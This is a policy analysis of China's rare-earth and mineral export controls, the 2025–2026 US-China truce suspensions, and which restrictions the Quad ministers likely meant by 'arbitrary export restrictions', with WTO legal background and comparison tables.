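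The ministry based its claim to authority over foreign companies on Article 49 of the dual-use regulations. Until then it had not explained how it would use the article, according to Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025). The controls follow two methods Washington has long used. Its "de minimis" rule covers foreign products that contain enough American content, and its "foreign direct product" rule covers foreign products made with American technology. CMS's *China tightens export controls on rare earths* uses the same names for the Chinese versions. The American content threshold is usually 25% of a product's value, or 10% for a few heavily sanctioned destinations. The Chinese threshold is 0.1%, although it applies to a much shorter list of products.

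### A motor that the threshold would catch

Suppose a company in Japan makes a 100-gram neodymium magnet containing 3 grams of Chinese dysprosium and sells the magnet for $10. At the 2025 oxide price of $239 a kilogram, the dysprosium is worth about 72 cents, or about 7% of the magnet's price, which is about 70 times the threshold. The dysprosium's true value would be somewhat higher, because the metal costs more than the oxide. The magnet contains about ten times as much neodymium, but the neodymium does not count because the ministry did not list it.

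A factory in Vietnam then builds the magnet into a $300 electric motor. Notice 61 covers parts and modules that contain listed magnets, and the dysprosium is now 0.24% of the motor's value. To ship the motor to a customer in Texas, the Vietnamese factory would need a licence from Beijing, even though neither the magnet nor the motor was made in China.

| Product containing the magnet | Price | Dysprosium as a share of price | Licence needed under the threshold? |
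|---|---|---|---|
| The magnet alone | $10 | 7.2% | Yes |
| Small motor | $300 | 0.24% | Yes |
| Larger motor | $1,000 | 0.07% | No |

A motor with this magnet would need a licence if its price were below about $717, and that cutoff would change with the market. If dysprosium tripled in price, it would make up 0.2% of the $1,000 motor's value, and that motor would need a licence too, even though its maker had changed nothing. The notice does not specify whose price to use or on what date, which is a serious gap in a rule based on a thousandth of a product's value.

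The Vietnamese factory could do the calculation only if the Japanese company told it how much Chinese dysprosium was in the magnet. So the ministry included a form, the Declaration of Compliance, in which each seller tells the next buyer the percentage and warns of the licence requirement. According to the form, the rule covers any independently usable product made from the controlled goods if the Chinese rare-earth content is above 0.1%. On a strict reading, this is broader than the notice's own list, which covers only magnets, targets and magnet-bearing parts, so a company making finished machines could not safely assume it was exempt.

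A company that depends on Chinese material would have a strong reason to comply with China's export controls, even though Beijing cannot stop a container from leaving the Vietnamese port of Haiphong. Beijing can refuse a Japanese magnet maker its next dysprosium licence or put a Vietnamese factory on a control list.

### Advanced chips and AI

The ministry also said it would in principle refuse applications under Notice 61 if the goods were for foreign military users, weapons of mass destruction or terrorism. It would also refuse buyers on China's control and watch lists, and subsidiaries in which those buyers hold at least half the shares. Exports for emergency medicine or disaster relief would need no licence, but exporters would have to email the ministry within ten working days after export.

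China would review exports for advanced chips case by case. This category covers logic chips made with 14-nanometre or finer technology, memory chips with at least 256 layers, and the equipment and materials for making and testing them. The 14-nanometre threshold is close to the one Washington adopted in 2022 to restrict China's access to chipmaking tools. A chip factory in Taiwan or Arizona that ordered a terbium target from a supplier in Japan would fall into this category, and so could a toolmaker buying a small motor for a wafer-handling machine.

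The notice covers AI research and development only if it has "potential military uses". This is narrower than many headlines implied, since an ordinary data centre does not qualify merely because it runs AI. But a general-purpose model can have military uses, so officials could apply the phrase to most leading AI developers. Case-by-case review would leave the chip industry unable to plan on either approval or refusal.

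The ministry said that foreign organisations had been passing Chinese rare earths on to military users, sometimes after processing them. Its spokesperson called controls on such goods common international practice, according to SMM's *The scope of rare earth items subject to this round of controls*. GMT8 Press' *Decision to implement export control on relevant rare earth materials overseas* reports that the ministry also presented the package as a way to keep the world's rare-earth supply chain secure and stable. The claim about diversion explains why the ministry wanted control over re-exports, but not why it set the threshold so low that ordinary civilian motors would need licences.

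### The truce of November 2025

Most of the package never took effect. Notices 55 to 58 were due to start on November 8, 2025, and the parts of Notice 61 on foreign-made goods on December 1. On November 7 the ministry and the customs administration suspended all six notices until November 10, 2026, in MOFCOM's *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025), so no foreign motor maker has ever needed a licence under the 0.1% rule. Only the technology controls in Notice 62 and the re-export part of Notice 61 had taken effect, and they were in force for 29 days.

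The suspension was part of a bargain Trump and President Xi Jinping reached in South Korea a week earlier. In return, Washington paused its "Affiliates Rule" for a year from November 10, 2025, according to *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, a note by the law firm Wiley. Under that rule, a company at least half owned by firms on an American restricted list would generally face the same restrictions as its owners. Notice 61 has a similar provision for subsidiaries. China also suspended the second clause of its December 2024 announcement, on gallium and the other materials, until November 27, 2026, but kept the ban on military users in force.

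The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) announced that China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers. It called this "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". Geopolitechs' *General License for Rare Earths and Critical Minerals* found notable differences between the fact sheet and the Chinese ministry's earlier statement.

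According to Trivium China's *Rare earth general licenses, soybean purchases show durability of US-China trade truce*, He Yadong more or less confirmed in December 2025 that the ministry was issuing general licences for rare earths, but did not say how many or exactly which products they covered. Washington was right that the licences were coming, but "removal" was an exaggeration, because exporters still need the ministry's approval under a general licence and must apply sale by sale without one.

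### What was in force in Atlanta, and what is in force now

By the time the Quad ministers met, Washington and Beijing had agreed to extend the truce but had not yet completed the formalities. At an eighth round of talks, held in New York and Washington from September 20 to 23, 2026, their negotiators agreed to extend the arrangements to January 10, 2027, and to keep discussing what should follow, according to Xinhua's *Eighth round of China-U.S. economic and trade consultations yields positive consensus* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi endorsed the extension during Xi's state visit that week.

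The ministry carried out the extension in steps. On November 9, the day before the first suspension ran out, it extended the pause on the October 2025 package to January 10, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The longer pause covers all six notices, according to Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026). The same day, the ministry also extended by two months its suspension of a ban on dual-use exports to 16 American entities, which it had put on its control list in April 2025. Exporters must still apply for licences to supply them, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

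Two weeks later, the ministry extended the suspension for gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials. Its November 23 order, reproduced in Xinhua's *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》第二款暂停实施* (2026), suspended the second clause from November 28, 2026, to January 27, 2027. This suspension ends 17 days after the one for the October package.

| Measure | On October 31, 2026 | In early December 2026 | End of current pause |
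|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony | In force | In force | No pause |
| Licences for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium | In force | In force | No pause |
| Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force | In force | No pause |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users | In force | In force | No pause |
| Near-ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US, and stricter graphite checks | Paused | Paused | January 27, 2027 |
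| October 2025 package, including the 0.1% rule | Paused | Paused | January 10, 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to 16 US entities | Paused | Paused | About January 10, 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports for Japanese military users and uses | In force | In force | No pause |

On the day of the Atlanta release, China's most sweeping rules were suspended, which matters for judging which restrictions the ministers had in mind. Exporters still needed licences for the seven rare earths and the minerals under older controls. Even for the United States, the pause in the near-ban on gallium means a return to ordinary licensing, not free trade. Japan gained least from the truce, because none of the suspensions covers the January 2026 measure.

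The talks have not settled what happens in January. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 but did not resolve their disputes over export controls, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). China's ministry says it expects the two sides to seek a further extension before the end of the year. The two leaders have another opportunity to talk in December at the G20 leaders' summit in the United States, which Xi intends to attend.

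If they do not agree, the October package takes effect on January 11, 2027, the date that Global Trade Alert now gives for Notice 61. The package's original starting dates passed long ago, so foreign manufacturers would get no further warning unless the ministry set new dates. A company that makes motors with Chinese dysprosium therefore has to work out its percentages now, even though the rule may never apply.

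## Which restrictions the ministers meant

In Atlanta the ministers criticised "arbitrary export restrictions" without saying whose, and IANS noted that the Japanese foreign ministry's account did not name China either. The target therefore has to be inferred. The evidence that the ministers meant China is very good, but the evidence about which Chinese measures they meant is patchier.

### Why the country is almost certainly China

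The best evidence is what Rubio said at a press conference on the day of the meeting. A Reuters reporter asked him whether the criticism was about China, according to Deng and Chu's *Quad's economic coercion claims slammed for double standards* (2026). Rubio answered that the Quad was not "an anti-China or anti-anybody coalition" and that its members worried about behaviours, not countries. In the longer quotation in The Korea Times' *Quad not 'anti-China', says Rubio as first summit in two years set* (2026), he added that the behaviours were "coming repetitively from one country. That's going to be obvious to everybody".

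Rubio's denial that the Quad exists to oppose China made the headlines, but it doesn't conflict with the rest of his answer, in which he all but confirmed that China's conduct had prompted the complaint. He was talking about the Quad's concerns in general, which also include confrontations at sea, so his answer points to China but not to any particular export restriction. He also spoke for only one of the four governments.

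The circumstances also suggest that the ministers meant China's restrictions. Japan had been extremely critical of Beijing's restrictions on mineral exports, and Washington was assembling a coalition of G20 countries worried about China's dominance in rare earths and other critical minerals, as Shalal reported. In June, Rubio had told American lawmakers that such worries now came up in virtually every major US diplomatic engagement, according to IANS's *China competition now drives nearly every US diplomatic conversation, says Rubio* (2026).

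The Quad's earlier texts also suggest that the ministers meant China. In July 2025 they expressed concern about relying on one country for refining, and only China refines enough different minerals to fit. The Star described the May 2026 wording on coercion as clearly aimed at China, and Jiji Press' *"Quad" Nations to Form New Energy Security Framework* gave reducing reliance on China as one purpose of the minerals framework. These are reporters' interpretations, and reporters read each other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of articles would suggest.

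Chinese commentators understood the ministers to mean China. A Global Times editorial, republished as People's Daily Online's *'The Quad is not an anti-China coalition'* (2026), concluded that the references "clearly pointed to" China. Chen Hong, a scholar at East China Normal University, complained to Deng and Chu that China had become the "unnamed central subject of every meeting". Liu Chang, spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, was more guarded, telling the South China Morning Post that cooperation between countries should "not target any third party".

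### Three tests for each measure

China has introduced so many mineral controls since 2023 that knowing the country does not settle which measure the ministers meant. Three questions help to rank the candidates:

- Was the measure in force, or threatened, in October 2026?
- Had it hurt a Quad member?
- Had that member called it coercive?

The third question matters because almost any export restriction hurts somebody, but a grievance usually gets into a joint statement only if a government takes it up. A measure can pass all three tests even if the drafters were not thinking of it, and the four governments have not published their drafts.

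### The measure against Japan

China's January 2026 ban on dual-use exports for Japanese military users and uses best fits the ministers' statement. It was in force on the day of the Atlanta meeting, and the truce between Washington and Beijing does not cover it. Japanese imports of dysprosium raw materials had fallen steeply. Slow licensing is the most likely explanation, but it is unconfirmed.

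Tokyo protested immediately. Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara called the measure unacceptable and objected that it singled out Japan, and the foreign ministry demanded that Beijing withdraw it. In its account of the Atlanta meeting, Japan counted arbitrary export restrictions as a form of economic coercion. Before the New Delhi meeting, Jiji Press' *Japan’s Motegi to Attend Quad Meeting in India* (2026) had linked the Quad's work on mineral supply chains to "China's increasing military and economic coercion".

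The ban also fits the definition of economic coercion better than the other candidates do. Beijing had demanded that Takaichi retract her remarks about Taiwan, and the Chinese commerce ministry cited those remarks when it announced the ban, publicly connecting the trade measure to a position Beijing wanted Japan to abandon. For most of the other controls, the evidence for such a connection is their timing.

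Chen argued that Japan was using the Quad to turn its bilateral concerns about China into a broader multilateral agenda. He meant this as a criticism, but it fairly describes what a government with a grievance does when it helps write a joint statement. The ministers first used "arbitrary export restrictions" in May 2026, less than five months after the ban, which suggests they may have meant the ban. But China's October 2025 package also came between the Quad's 2025 statement and the first use of the phrase, so the timing doesn't show which of the two they meant.

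### The rare-earth licences and the suspended package

The licence requirement of April 2025 for seven rare earths was also in force, and it applies to buyers in all four Quad countries. Within two months, Ford had stopped production at its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week and Suzuki had suspended production of the Swift in Japan because parts containing rare earths had run short. The Quad ministers met in Washington on July 1, less than three months after the announcement, and wrote of an "abrupt constriction" of supply. They were probably describing the effects of the licence requirement, since no other event that spring seems to fit.

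It meets the third test less well. In May 2025 Trump accused China of violating the tariff truce that the two countries had just reached in Geneva, and American officials cited delays in issuing licences. They were complaining more about a broken promise than about coercion. The White House has since announced the de facto removal of the controls, which makes it hard for it to protest loudly about them, though it can still sign a sentence that names no country or measure.

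The October 2025 package has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. That month the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, called it "economic coercion" against every country in the world. The package was already suspended when the ministers met, but the suspension had only ten weeks left, so the package passes the first test as a threat.

Harm from the package is harder to find. The content rule for foreign-made goods never applied, and the cost of preparing for it did much less harm than an idle assembly line. The ministers also wrote of restrictions, not threatened ones. They may well have had the package in mind, but the case for that is weaker than the case that they meant the licences buyers were already dealing with.

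### India's magnets and machines

India's complaints concern China's April 2025 licence requirement, which also covers magnets containing the listed metals, and several limits that Beijing never published. Reuters reported in June 2025 that Maruti Suzuki, India's largest carmaker, had cut its April–September production target for its first electric car from about 26,500 to 8,200.

Indian companies also had trouble that year getting Chinese tunnel-boring machines, speciality fertilisers and equipment for phone factories. Deliveries came late or not at all, although Beijing had announced no ban on selling these goods to India.

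Jaishankar raised the problem in Beijing in July 2025, saying it was critical to avoid "restrictive trade measures and roadblocks". A month later, Indian officials said that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had promised to address India's needs for fertilisers, rare earths and tunnelling machines. By the end of October 2025, a few Indian companies had received magnet licences.

The harm was clear, but India's official complaint was mild. India was trying to repair relations with Beijing after years of border tension, and it complained of "roadblocks", a gentler word than "coercion". It accepted "coercion" in the Quad's joint texts, which do not identify who is doing the coercing. The first test is difficult to apply to the unpublished limits because nobody would announce that they had ended.

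Magnets are still probably part of what India had in mind, since the same rule had also hurt American and Japanese factories. Jaishankar may also have been thinking of tunnelling machines, but that is a guess. The Atlanta wording could cover them, because the ministers no longer tied their complaint to minerals.

### Australia's experience of import restrictions

Australia has experienced Chinese economic pressure through restrictions on its exports to China rather than on China's own exports. In April 2020 the Australian government called for an independent inquiry into the origins of COVID-19. Over the following year, China imposed duties of 80.5% on Australian barley and up to about 218% on wine, and it blocked or delayed shipments of beef, coal, timber and lobster. The measures affected trade worth about A$20 billion a year.

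These were import restrictions. China was refusing to buy Australian goods, so the phrase "arbitrary export restrictions" does not cover them, although the broader term "economic coercion" does. They would also fail the first test, because China had lifted almost all of them by the end of 2024. The episode probably still made Australia more willing to agree to the sentence.

Chinese export controls affect Australia less directly than they affect Japan. Australia has no large car or magnet industry that a dysprosium shortage could disrupt, and its rare-earth producer, Lynas, can charge more when Chinese supplies are scarce. Australia therefore probably joined the complaint more because of its allies and its experience of Chinese trade restrictions in 2020 than because of any current loss.

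### Restrictions by other countries

Countries other than China also limit mineral exports. Indonesia banned exports of nickel ore in 2020 to make companies build smelters in the country. The European Union challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization and won before a panel in 2022, but Indonesia appealed and kept the ban.

Indonesia's ban arguably hurt Australia, a Quad member. Indonesian smelters, many of them Chinese-owned, produced so much cheap nickel that the mining company BHP suspended its nickel business in Western Australia in 2024. The Australian miners suffered from a surplus of refined nickel, not from a shortage of Indonesian ore, so the ministers' complaint about overcapacity describes their problem better than the complaint about export restrictions.

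Indonesia was also trying to attract factories, not to change another government's policy. The United States has negotiated directly with Indonesia, which agreed in a July 2025 joint statement to remove its restrictions on critical mineral exports to the United States. In the same release, the Quad ministers were also trying to win over Southeast Asia by promising ASEAN countries money for recycling.

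Indonesia's cuts to its gas exports are a closer match in timing, since The Jakarta Post was reporting on them in the week before the meeting. But the reported dispute was with Singapore, which is not a Quad member, and the ministers had been using the phrase since May.

The Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines most of the world's cobalt, suspended exports in February 2025 to raise a very low price, and replaced the suspension with quotas that October. The quota for 2026 is 96,600 tonnes, less than half of what the country mined in 2024. Chinese refiners felt the shortage first because they buy nearly all of Congo's cobalt. In December 2025, the United States signed a strategic partnership with Congo that covers minerals. It would be odd for the United States to denounce a new partner for a policy that mainly inconveniences China.

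The table shows how the candidates compare.

| Measure | In force or threatened in October 2026? | Harm to a Quad member | Did that member call it coercive? | As a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's January 2026 ban on dual-use exports to Japan | In force | Sharp fall in Japan's dysprosium imports | Japan protested and treats such restrictions as coercion | Very probable |
| China's April 2025 rare-earth licences | In force | Stoppages at Ford and Suzuki; shortages in India | Complaints, mostly in other terms | Probable |
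| China's October 2025 package | Threatened | Mainly the cost of preparing | Yes, the United States | Probable, but weaker |
| China's unpublished limits on machines and fertilisers for India | Unclear | Delays for Indian companies | No, India spoke of "roadblocks" | A guess |
| Indonesia's nickel ore ban | In force | Indirect, to Australian miners | No | Unlikely |
| Congo's cobalt quotas | In force | Higher prices | No | Unlikely |

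The only firm conclusion is that the ministers meant China. They may not have agreed on a list of measures, and they did not need to. Japan could have accepted the sentence with the January ban in mind, and India with restrictions on magnets in mind.

### Why the four did not name China

The Quad habitually leaves China's name out of its statements. In their May 2026 joint statement, the ministers condemned North Korea by name for its weapons programmes, but objected to the use of water cannon, ramming and the militarisation of disputed features in the South China Sea without naming China. They also praised an arbitration award "rendered ten years ago" without mentioning that China lost the case. The omission in Atlanta is therefore weak evidence of how strongly the ministers felt.

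The habit suits India and Australia. Any member can keep a sentence out of a joint text, so the wording tends to go only as far as the most cautious government will accept. India imported about $113 billion of goods from China in the year to March 2025, and its factories depend on Chinese parts. China buys about a third of Australia's goods exports, above all iron ore. Chen told Deng and Chu that India values its strategic autonomy and that Australia had little reason to sacrifice a hard-won improvement in relations with China. A Chinese scholar speaking to a state newspaper has an interest in making the Quad look divided, but the trade figures support him on this point.

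The United States had its own reason in October, as Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen within weeks and the truce on rare earths needed renewing. The May meeting had similar timing, coming ten days after Trump's state visit to China, according to AFP's *Rubio pushes Quad unity* (2026). Edgard Kagan, a former US ambassador to Malaysia, told the South China Morning Post that holding the Quad summit just before the Shenzhen talks was meant more to strengthen Washington's negotiating position than to send Beijing a signal, The Korea Times reported. On that view, the Americans wanted their partners' written support more than a public quarrel with Beijing.

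Still, the talks cannot be the main explanation. The Quad's leaders also avoided naming China in their complaints at the 2024 summit in Wilmington, Delaware, even though the Biden administration was openly criticising Beijing at the time. The talks probably reinforced a choice the four countries would have made anyway.

They may also have made the partners more careful. The Stimson Center's *Takeaways from the Quad Foreign Ministers Meeting* says Trump's engagement with China had raised questions in the region about how committed the United States was to working with its partners. A government that names China takes a risk for nothing if Washington then makes a separate deal with Beijing.

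The G20 setting is a plausible but weaker explanation. China was part of the wider meeting Rubio was hosting, and an open accusation could have dominated it. Naming China might also have hurt the American effort to recruit other G20 countries, many of which export heavily to China and would hesitate to join a group that had just accused it. None of the ministers has confirmed this explanation.

Japan's foreign ministry also left China's name out of its own account of the meeting, and this omission is the hardest to explain by caution. Japan was already in an open dispute with Beijing and did not need the other three governments' consent for that account. It may have wanted to stay close to the agreed text, or to leave room for a settlement over the January ban.

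## When an export restriction is arbitrary

The ministers never explained what separates an arbitrary export restriction from an acceptable one. They need a distinction because all four Quad governments control exports themselves. In May, the ministers gave arbitrary restrictions and price manipulation as examples of "economic coercion and non-market policies and practices", according to The Tribune's *Quad unveils new push on critical minerals, AI, energy security*. The wording suggests that they object to a government's motives as well as its procedures, but it is too vague to determine whether a particular restriction is arbitrary.

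World trade law has a fuller test of whether an export restriction is arbitrary. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which dates from 1947, is the World Trade Organization (WTO)'s main treaty on goods. It binds China and all four Quad countries.

### The general ban and its exceptions

Article XI of the GATT allows governments to tax exports but not to limit them in other ways, whether through "quotas, import or export licences or other measures". In 1988, a GATT panel interpreted "other measures" broadly when it ruled against Japan for pressing its chipmakers not to export below cost. An informal instruction can therefore break the rule if someone can prove it exists.

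Article XI lets a government limit exports temporarily to relieve a critical shortage of food or another essential product. Under Article XIII, a government that restricts exports of a product to one country must restrict them in a similar way to all other countries. Article X requires governments to administer their trade rules in a "uniform, impartial and reasonable manner".

Article XX of the GATT lists general exceptions, including measures to protect health and to conserve exhaustible natural resources. The Quad ministers' word "arbitrary" appears in its opening paragraph, which bars governments from using an exception to practise "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination" among countries in the same situation, or to hide a trade barrier. "Arbitrary" here describes unequal treatment, and an export restriction can be illegal without being arbitrary in this sense.

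Article XXI, the security exception, allows a government to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, if the action concerns nuclear materials, arms or supplies for a military, or is taken during a war or other "emergency in international relations".

### The 2014 ruling on Chinese quotas

The United States challenged China's export restrictions on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum in March 2012, and the European Union and Japan brought parallel complaints. India and Australia joined as third parties, which can present their views to the panel, so all four Quad members took part. *Measures Related to the Exportation of Rare Earths, Tungsten and Molybdenum*, a case history from the Office of the US Trade Representative, gives the sequence of events.

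*China–Rare Earths* (Bond and Trachtman, 2016) reports that China cut its rare-earth export quotas by more than half between 2005 and 2010, and that world prices rose more than sevenfold. China also taxed the exports. The GATT generally permits export taxes, but China had promised to give up most of them when it joined the WTO in 2001.

China conceded that it had broken both commitments, but defended the quotas as conservation and the taxes as protection for human health. The defence had some substance, since mining and refining rare earths causes pollution and officials had closed some mines. Its weakness was that foreign buyers bore the cost.

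A made-up market shows why. Chinese mines produce 100 tonnes of a metal, which sells everywhere for $10 a kilogram. The government wants to cut mining to 90 tonnes. It can cap exports at 24 tonnes or tax the mines $2 a kilogram. The figures below assume supply and demand change linearly with price.

| | No restriction | Export quota of 24 tonnes | Mining tax of $2 a kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mined in China | 100 tonnes | 90 tonnes | 90 tonnes |
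| Used in China | 60 tonnes | 66 tonnes | 54 tonnes |
| Used abroad | 40 tonnes | 24 tonnes | 36 tonnes |
| Price in China | $10 | $9 | $11 |
| Price abroad | $10 | $14 | $11 |

The export quota and the production tax reduce mining by the same amount. Under the quota, Chinese factories pay less than before and use more, while foreign factories give up 16 tonnes. Under the tax, all factories pay the same price and use less. Bond and Trachtman make this argument with supply and demand curves, and conclude that a production tax can always conserve as much as an export quota without favouring anyone.

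To support their complaint, the complainants submitted expert evidence that the export prices of 24 rare-earth products doubled on average relative to Chinese prices in the six months after China tightened the quota. In March 2014 the panel found that China had designed the quotas to reserve material for its own manufacturers, which it was encouraging to export finished goods, according to *WTO Law and the Right to Regulate* from the American Society of International Law (ASIL). The health defence failed for a similar reason, since the taxes raised prices only outside China.

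China replied that the quotas signaled to foreign users that they should find other sources, and that exporters had not filled the 2012 quota. The panel answered that China could have curbed smuggling and limited domestic consumption instead. In August 2014 the Appellate Body, the WTO's standing court of appeal, upheld all the panel's main findings.

Bond and Trachtman point out that the quotas did reduce mining somewhat, which the Appellate Body seemed to ignore when it found no connection with conservation. They also know of no policy reason why China could use environmental protection to defend its quotas but not its taxes, and one panelist dissented on the same issue. Neither objection accounts for the gap between Chinese and foreign prices.

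China's commerce ministry promised to keep improving its management of such resources "in a WTO-consistent manner", according to the South China Morning Post's *China loses appeal against WTO ruling*. China ended the quotas in January 2015 and the taxes on May 1, a day before its deadline. In USTR's *Statement by U.S. Trade Representative Michael Froman on Chinese Policies* (2015), Froman said the restrictions had made American manufacturers pay up to 300% more than Chinese competitors. In *China eases export restrictions of rare earth metals* (2015), however, the Bank of Finland's research institute, BOFIT, expected their removal to have little effect on prices because exports had been below the quotas for years.

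DW's *China scraps rare earths caps* (2015) noted that exporters still needed a licence. Article XI names licences alongside quotas, so a licence that officials can refuse also needs an exception to justify it. China justifies the controls it has introduced since 2023 on security and non-proliferation grounds, which moves the legal argument from Article XX to Article XXI, where panels give governments more discretion.

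### How panels have read the security exception

A WTO panel first ruled on Article XXI in April 2019, in a case Ukraine had brought over Russian limits on road and rail transit. Russia argued that it alone could decide whether the exception applied. The phrase "which it considers" was ambiguous. It could let a government decide for itself only whether its action was necessary, or also whether the action served security, or even whether an emergency existed. According to Herbert Smith Freehills' *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception*, the panel chose the first reading, so a government judges necessity for itself, but a panel can review the other two questions at least to some extent.

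Russia won anyway, because the panel accepted that its conflict with Ukraine was an emergency and that it had acted in good faith, according to Thompson Hine's *WTO Dispute Settlement Panel's Decision to Rule on National Security Exception* (2019). Later panels were stricter. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's complete break with Qatar was an emergency, but not that it justified failing to prosecute people who pirated a Qatari sports broadcaster's content. In December 2022 panels rejected the security defense for American steel and aluminum tariffs because they found no emergency serious enough. Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* reports that every panel to consider the question has disagreed with Washington's view that each government alone can judge whether the exception applies.

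On this reading, China could probably defend refusing dysprosium to a foreign missile maker, since the exception covers supplies for a military. It would have more trouble defending a licence delay that stops a car factory. Against Japan it might also claim an emergency, but the two countries still have diplomatic relations and trade heavily, and a prime minister's answer in parliament is much less serious than the war in Ukraine.

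The United States wants to remove even this limited review. In March 2026 it proposed that each WTO member decide for itself whether a measure is necessary and whether the required circumstances exist. A panel would only note that a government had invoked security, according to *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026). If members agreed, China could end any case against its licences by citing security. In a similar 2024 proposal, the Biden administration stressed that the injured country could still claim a "rebalancing" of trade benefits. It is unclear from the quoted text whether the Trump administration agrees.

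The United States can still denounce a restriction that it thinks no court should judge, but it can hardly appeal to an outside standard in doing so. The Atlanta release does not mention one.

### Why a ruling might go unenforced

A complainant would also face a practical obstacle, because the WTO's Appellate Body cannot hear appeals. It needs three members to do so and has had too few since December 2019 because the United States blocks every appointment. On November 24, 2026, Colombia made the 102nd request to start filling the vacancies, on behalf of 132 members. The United States refused again, saying the body had created rights and obligations that governments never agreed to, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

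Panels still hear cases and issue reports, but a losing government can appeal to a body that is unable to hear the appeal. Members cannot adopt a report while an appeal is pending, so the winner never gets permission to retaliate. Indonesia appealed in this way after losing the nickel case, and the United States did the same after losing over steel.

Some WTO members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. Australia, China and Japan take part, but India and the United States do not. Japan, which has the strongest grievance of the Quad countries, could therefore get a binding ruling against China. But even when the whole dispute system was working, China took more than three years after the first complaint in 2012 to end its export taxes, which is too long for a factory with six weeks' stock of dysprosium.

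### The Chinese charge of double standards

Chinese scholars criticised the Atlanta release in interviews with Deng and Chu for Global Times, a state-media newspaper. Chen Hong argued that the United States describes its own export controls as national security, but when China applies its laws in the same way, "Washington labels them economic coercion". Xin Qiang of Fudan University added that Washington subsidises chip factories through its CHIPS and Science Act while accusing China of undermining market rules. He attributed the complaint to anxiety about Chinese competition.

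Zhou Mi, who works at a research institute under China's commerce ministry, asked "who disrupted these supply chains in the first place". Several Chinese controls did follow American or Dutch measures by a few days, which gives him some support. But his argument undercuts the ministry's own explanation, because if China restricted rare earths in retaliation for US tariffs, the risk that a missile maker might get samarium was at most part of the reason. His argument also doesn't explain the measure against Japan, which followed a remark about Taiwan rather than a Japanese trade restriction.

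Chen's point about legality also proves little, because American officials act under American law too. The comparison itself is fair, since both governments cite military risk to restrict civilian buyers and both claim authority over goods that foreign companies make. China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022. The United States answered that the WTO was not the place to settle national security questions, and China could give the same answer about its dysprosium controls.

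### Narrow controls and broad cutoffs

The Quad's best answer is that a narrow control on military technology differs from a broad cutoff that a government uses as leverage. The American rules of October 2022 were fairly close to a narrow control. They covered AI chips above a published performance threshold and the equipment to make advanced chips, but left most ordinary electronics alone. The US government asked for nothing in return for lifting them. China's rare-earth licences affect everyday manufacturing more, because even a small shortage of dysprosium can stop an assembly line, while a Chinese company that can't get the best AI chips can keep making its existing products.

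The American chip rules are only partly narrow, though. They apply to every buyer in China, including hospitals and online shops, on the ground that officials cannot reliably tell which chips will end up with the military. China's ministry uses the same reasoning about diverted rare earths. The American rules are also meant to slow a whole field of Chinese computing, with large losses for civilian users.

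The claim about leverage is harder to defend because of what Washington did in 2025. In April it began requiring licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within US export limits. In July it let sales resume, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the decision to the deal with China on magnets. The following month Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from those sales, which does nothing to keep the chips from the Chinese military.

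Washington had also restricted sales to China of chip-design software and ethane, a raw material for plastics, in May, while American companies were waiting for Chinese rare-earth licences. It lifted the restrictions in July, once China had agreed to speed up the licences. The episode is hard to see as anything but a broad cutoff meant to gain leverage, even if Washington was responding to Chinese pressure.

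Japan has also been accused of restricting exports arbitrarily. In July 2019 it tightened licensing for three chemicals that South Korean companies needed to make chips and displays, months after South Korean courts had ordered Japanese firms to compensate wartime forced labourers. Japan cited security and denied retaliating. South Korea did not believe this and complained to the WTO, then dropped the case in 2023 as relations improved.

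So the distinction is sound, but all of these governments have to apply it to each measure, and sometimes to the same measure at different dates, rather than judge a restriction by which country is exporting.

### Four measures under the same criteria

One test of what counts as arbitrary involves two Quad members, India and Japan. In June 2025, Reuters reported that the Indian government had asked IREL, a state-owned miner, to suspend a 2012 agreement to supply rare earths for export to Japan. India wanted the material, mainly neodymium, for its own industry after China imposed a licence requirement in April. A subsidiary of the Japanese trading company Toyota Tsusho processed IREL's rare earths in India and had shipped more than 1,000 tonnes to Japan in 2024. IREL reportedly could not stop supplies immediately because the agreement was between the two governments, and it hoped for a friendly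 settlement.

The table applies five criteria to this request and three other measures. The first four, purpose, breadth, predictability and discrimination, follow from the GATT articles and the 2014 ruling. The fifth, political demands, comes from the ministers' complaint about coercion, because the GATT has no separate rule against such demands.

| Criterion | US controls on AI chips, from 2022 | China's rare-earth licences, April 2025 | China's measure against Japan, January 2026 | India's reported request, June 2025 |
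|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Limit China's military use of advanced computing | Security and non-proliferation | Security, non-proliferation and Takaichi's Taiwan remarks | Keep material for Indian industry |
| Breadth | Chips above a threshold, but all buyers in China | Seven metals and related magnets, with many civilian uses | All dual-use goods, in principle only for military purposes | One company's supplies |
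| Predictability | Published thresholds, but frequent changes | No notice; long reviews | No notice; vague clause on military strength | No published rule reported |
| Discrimination | China and certain other countries | All countries on paper; the White House announced general licences for American users | Japan only | Japan only, because of the contract |
| Link to a political demand | None at first; part of trade bargaining in 2025 | No published demand, but close timing with US tariffs | Strong: Beijing wanted the remarks retracted | None reported |

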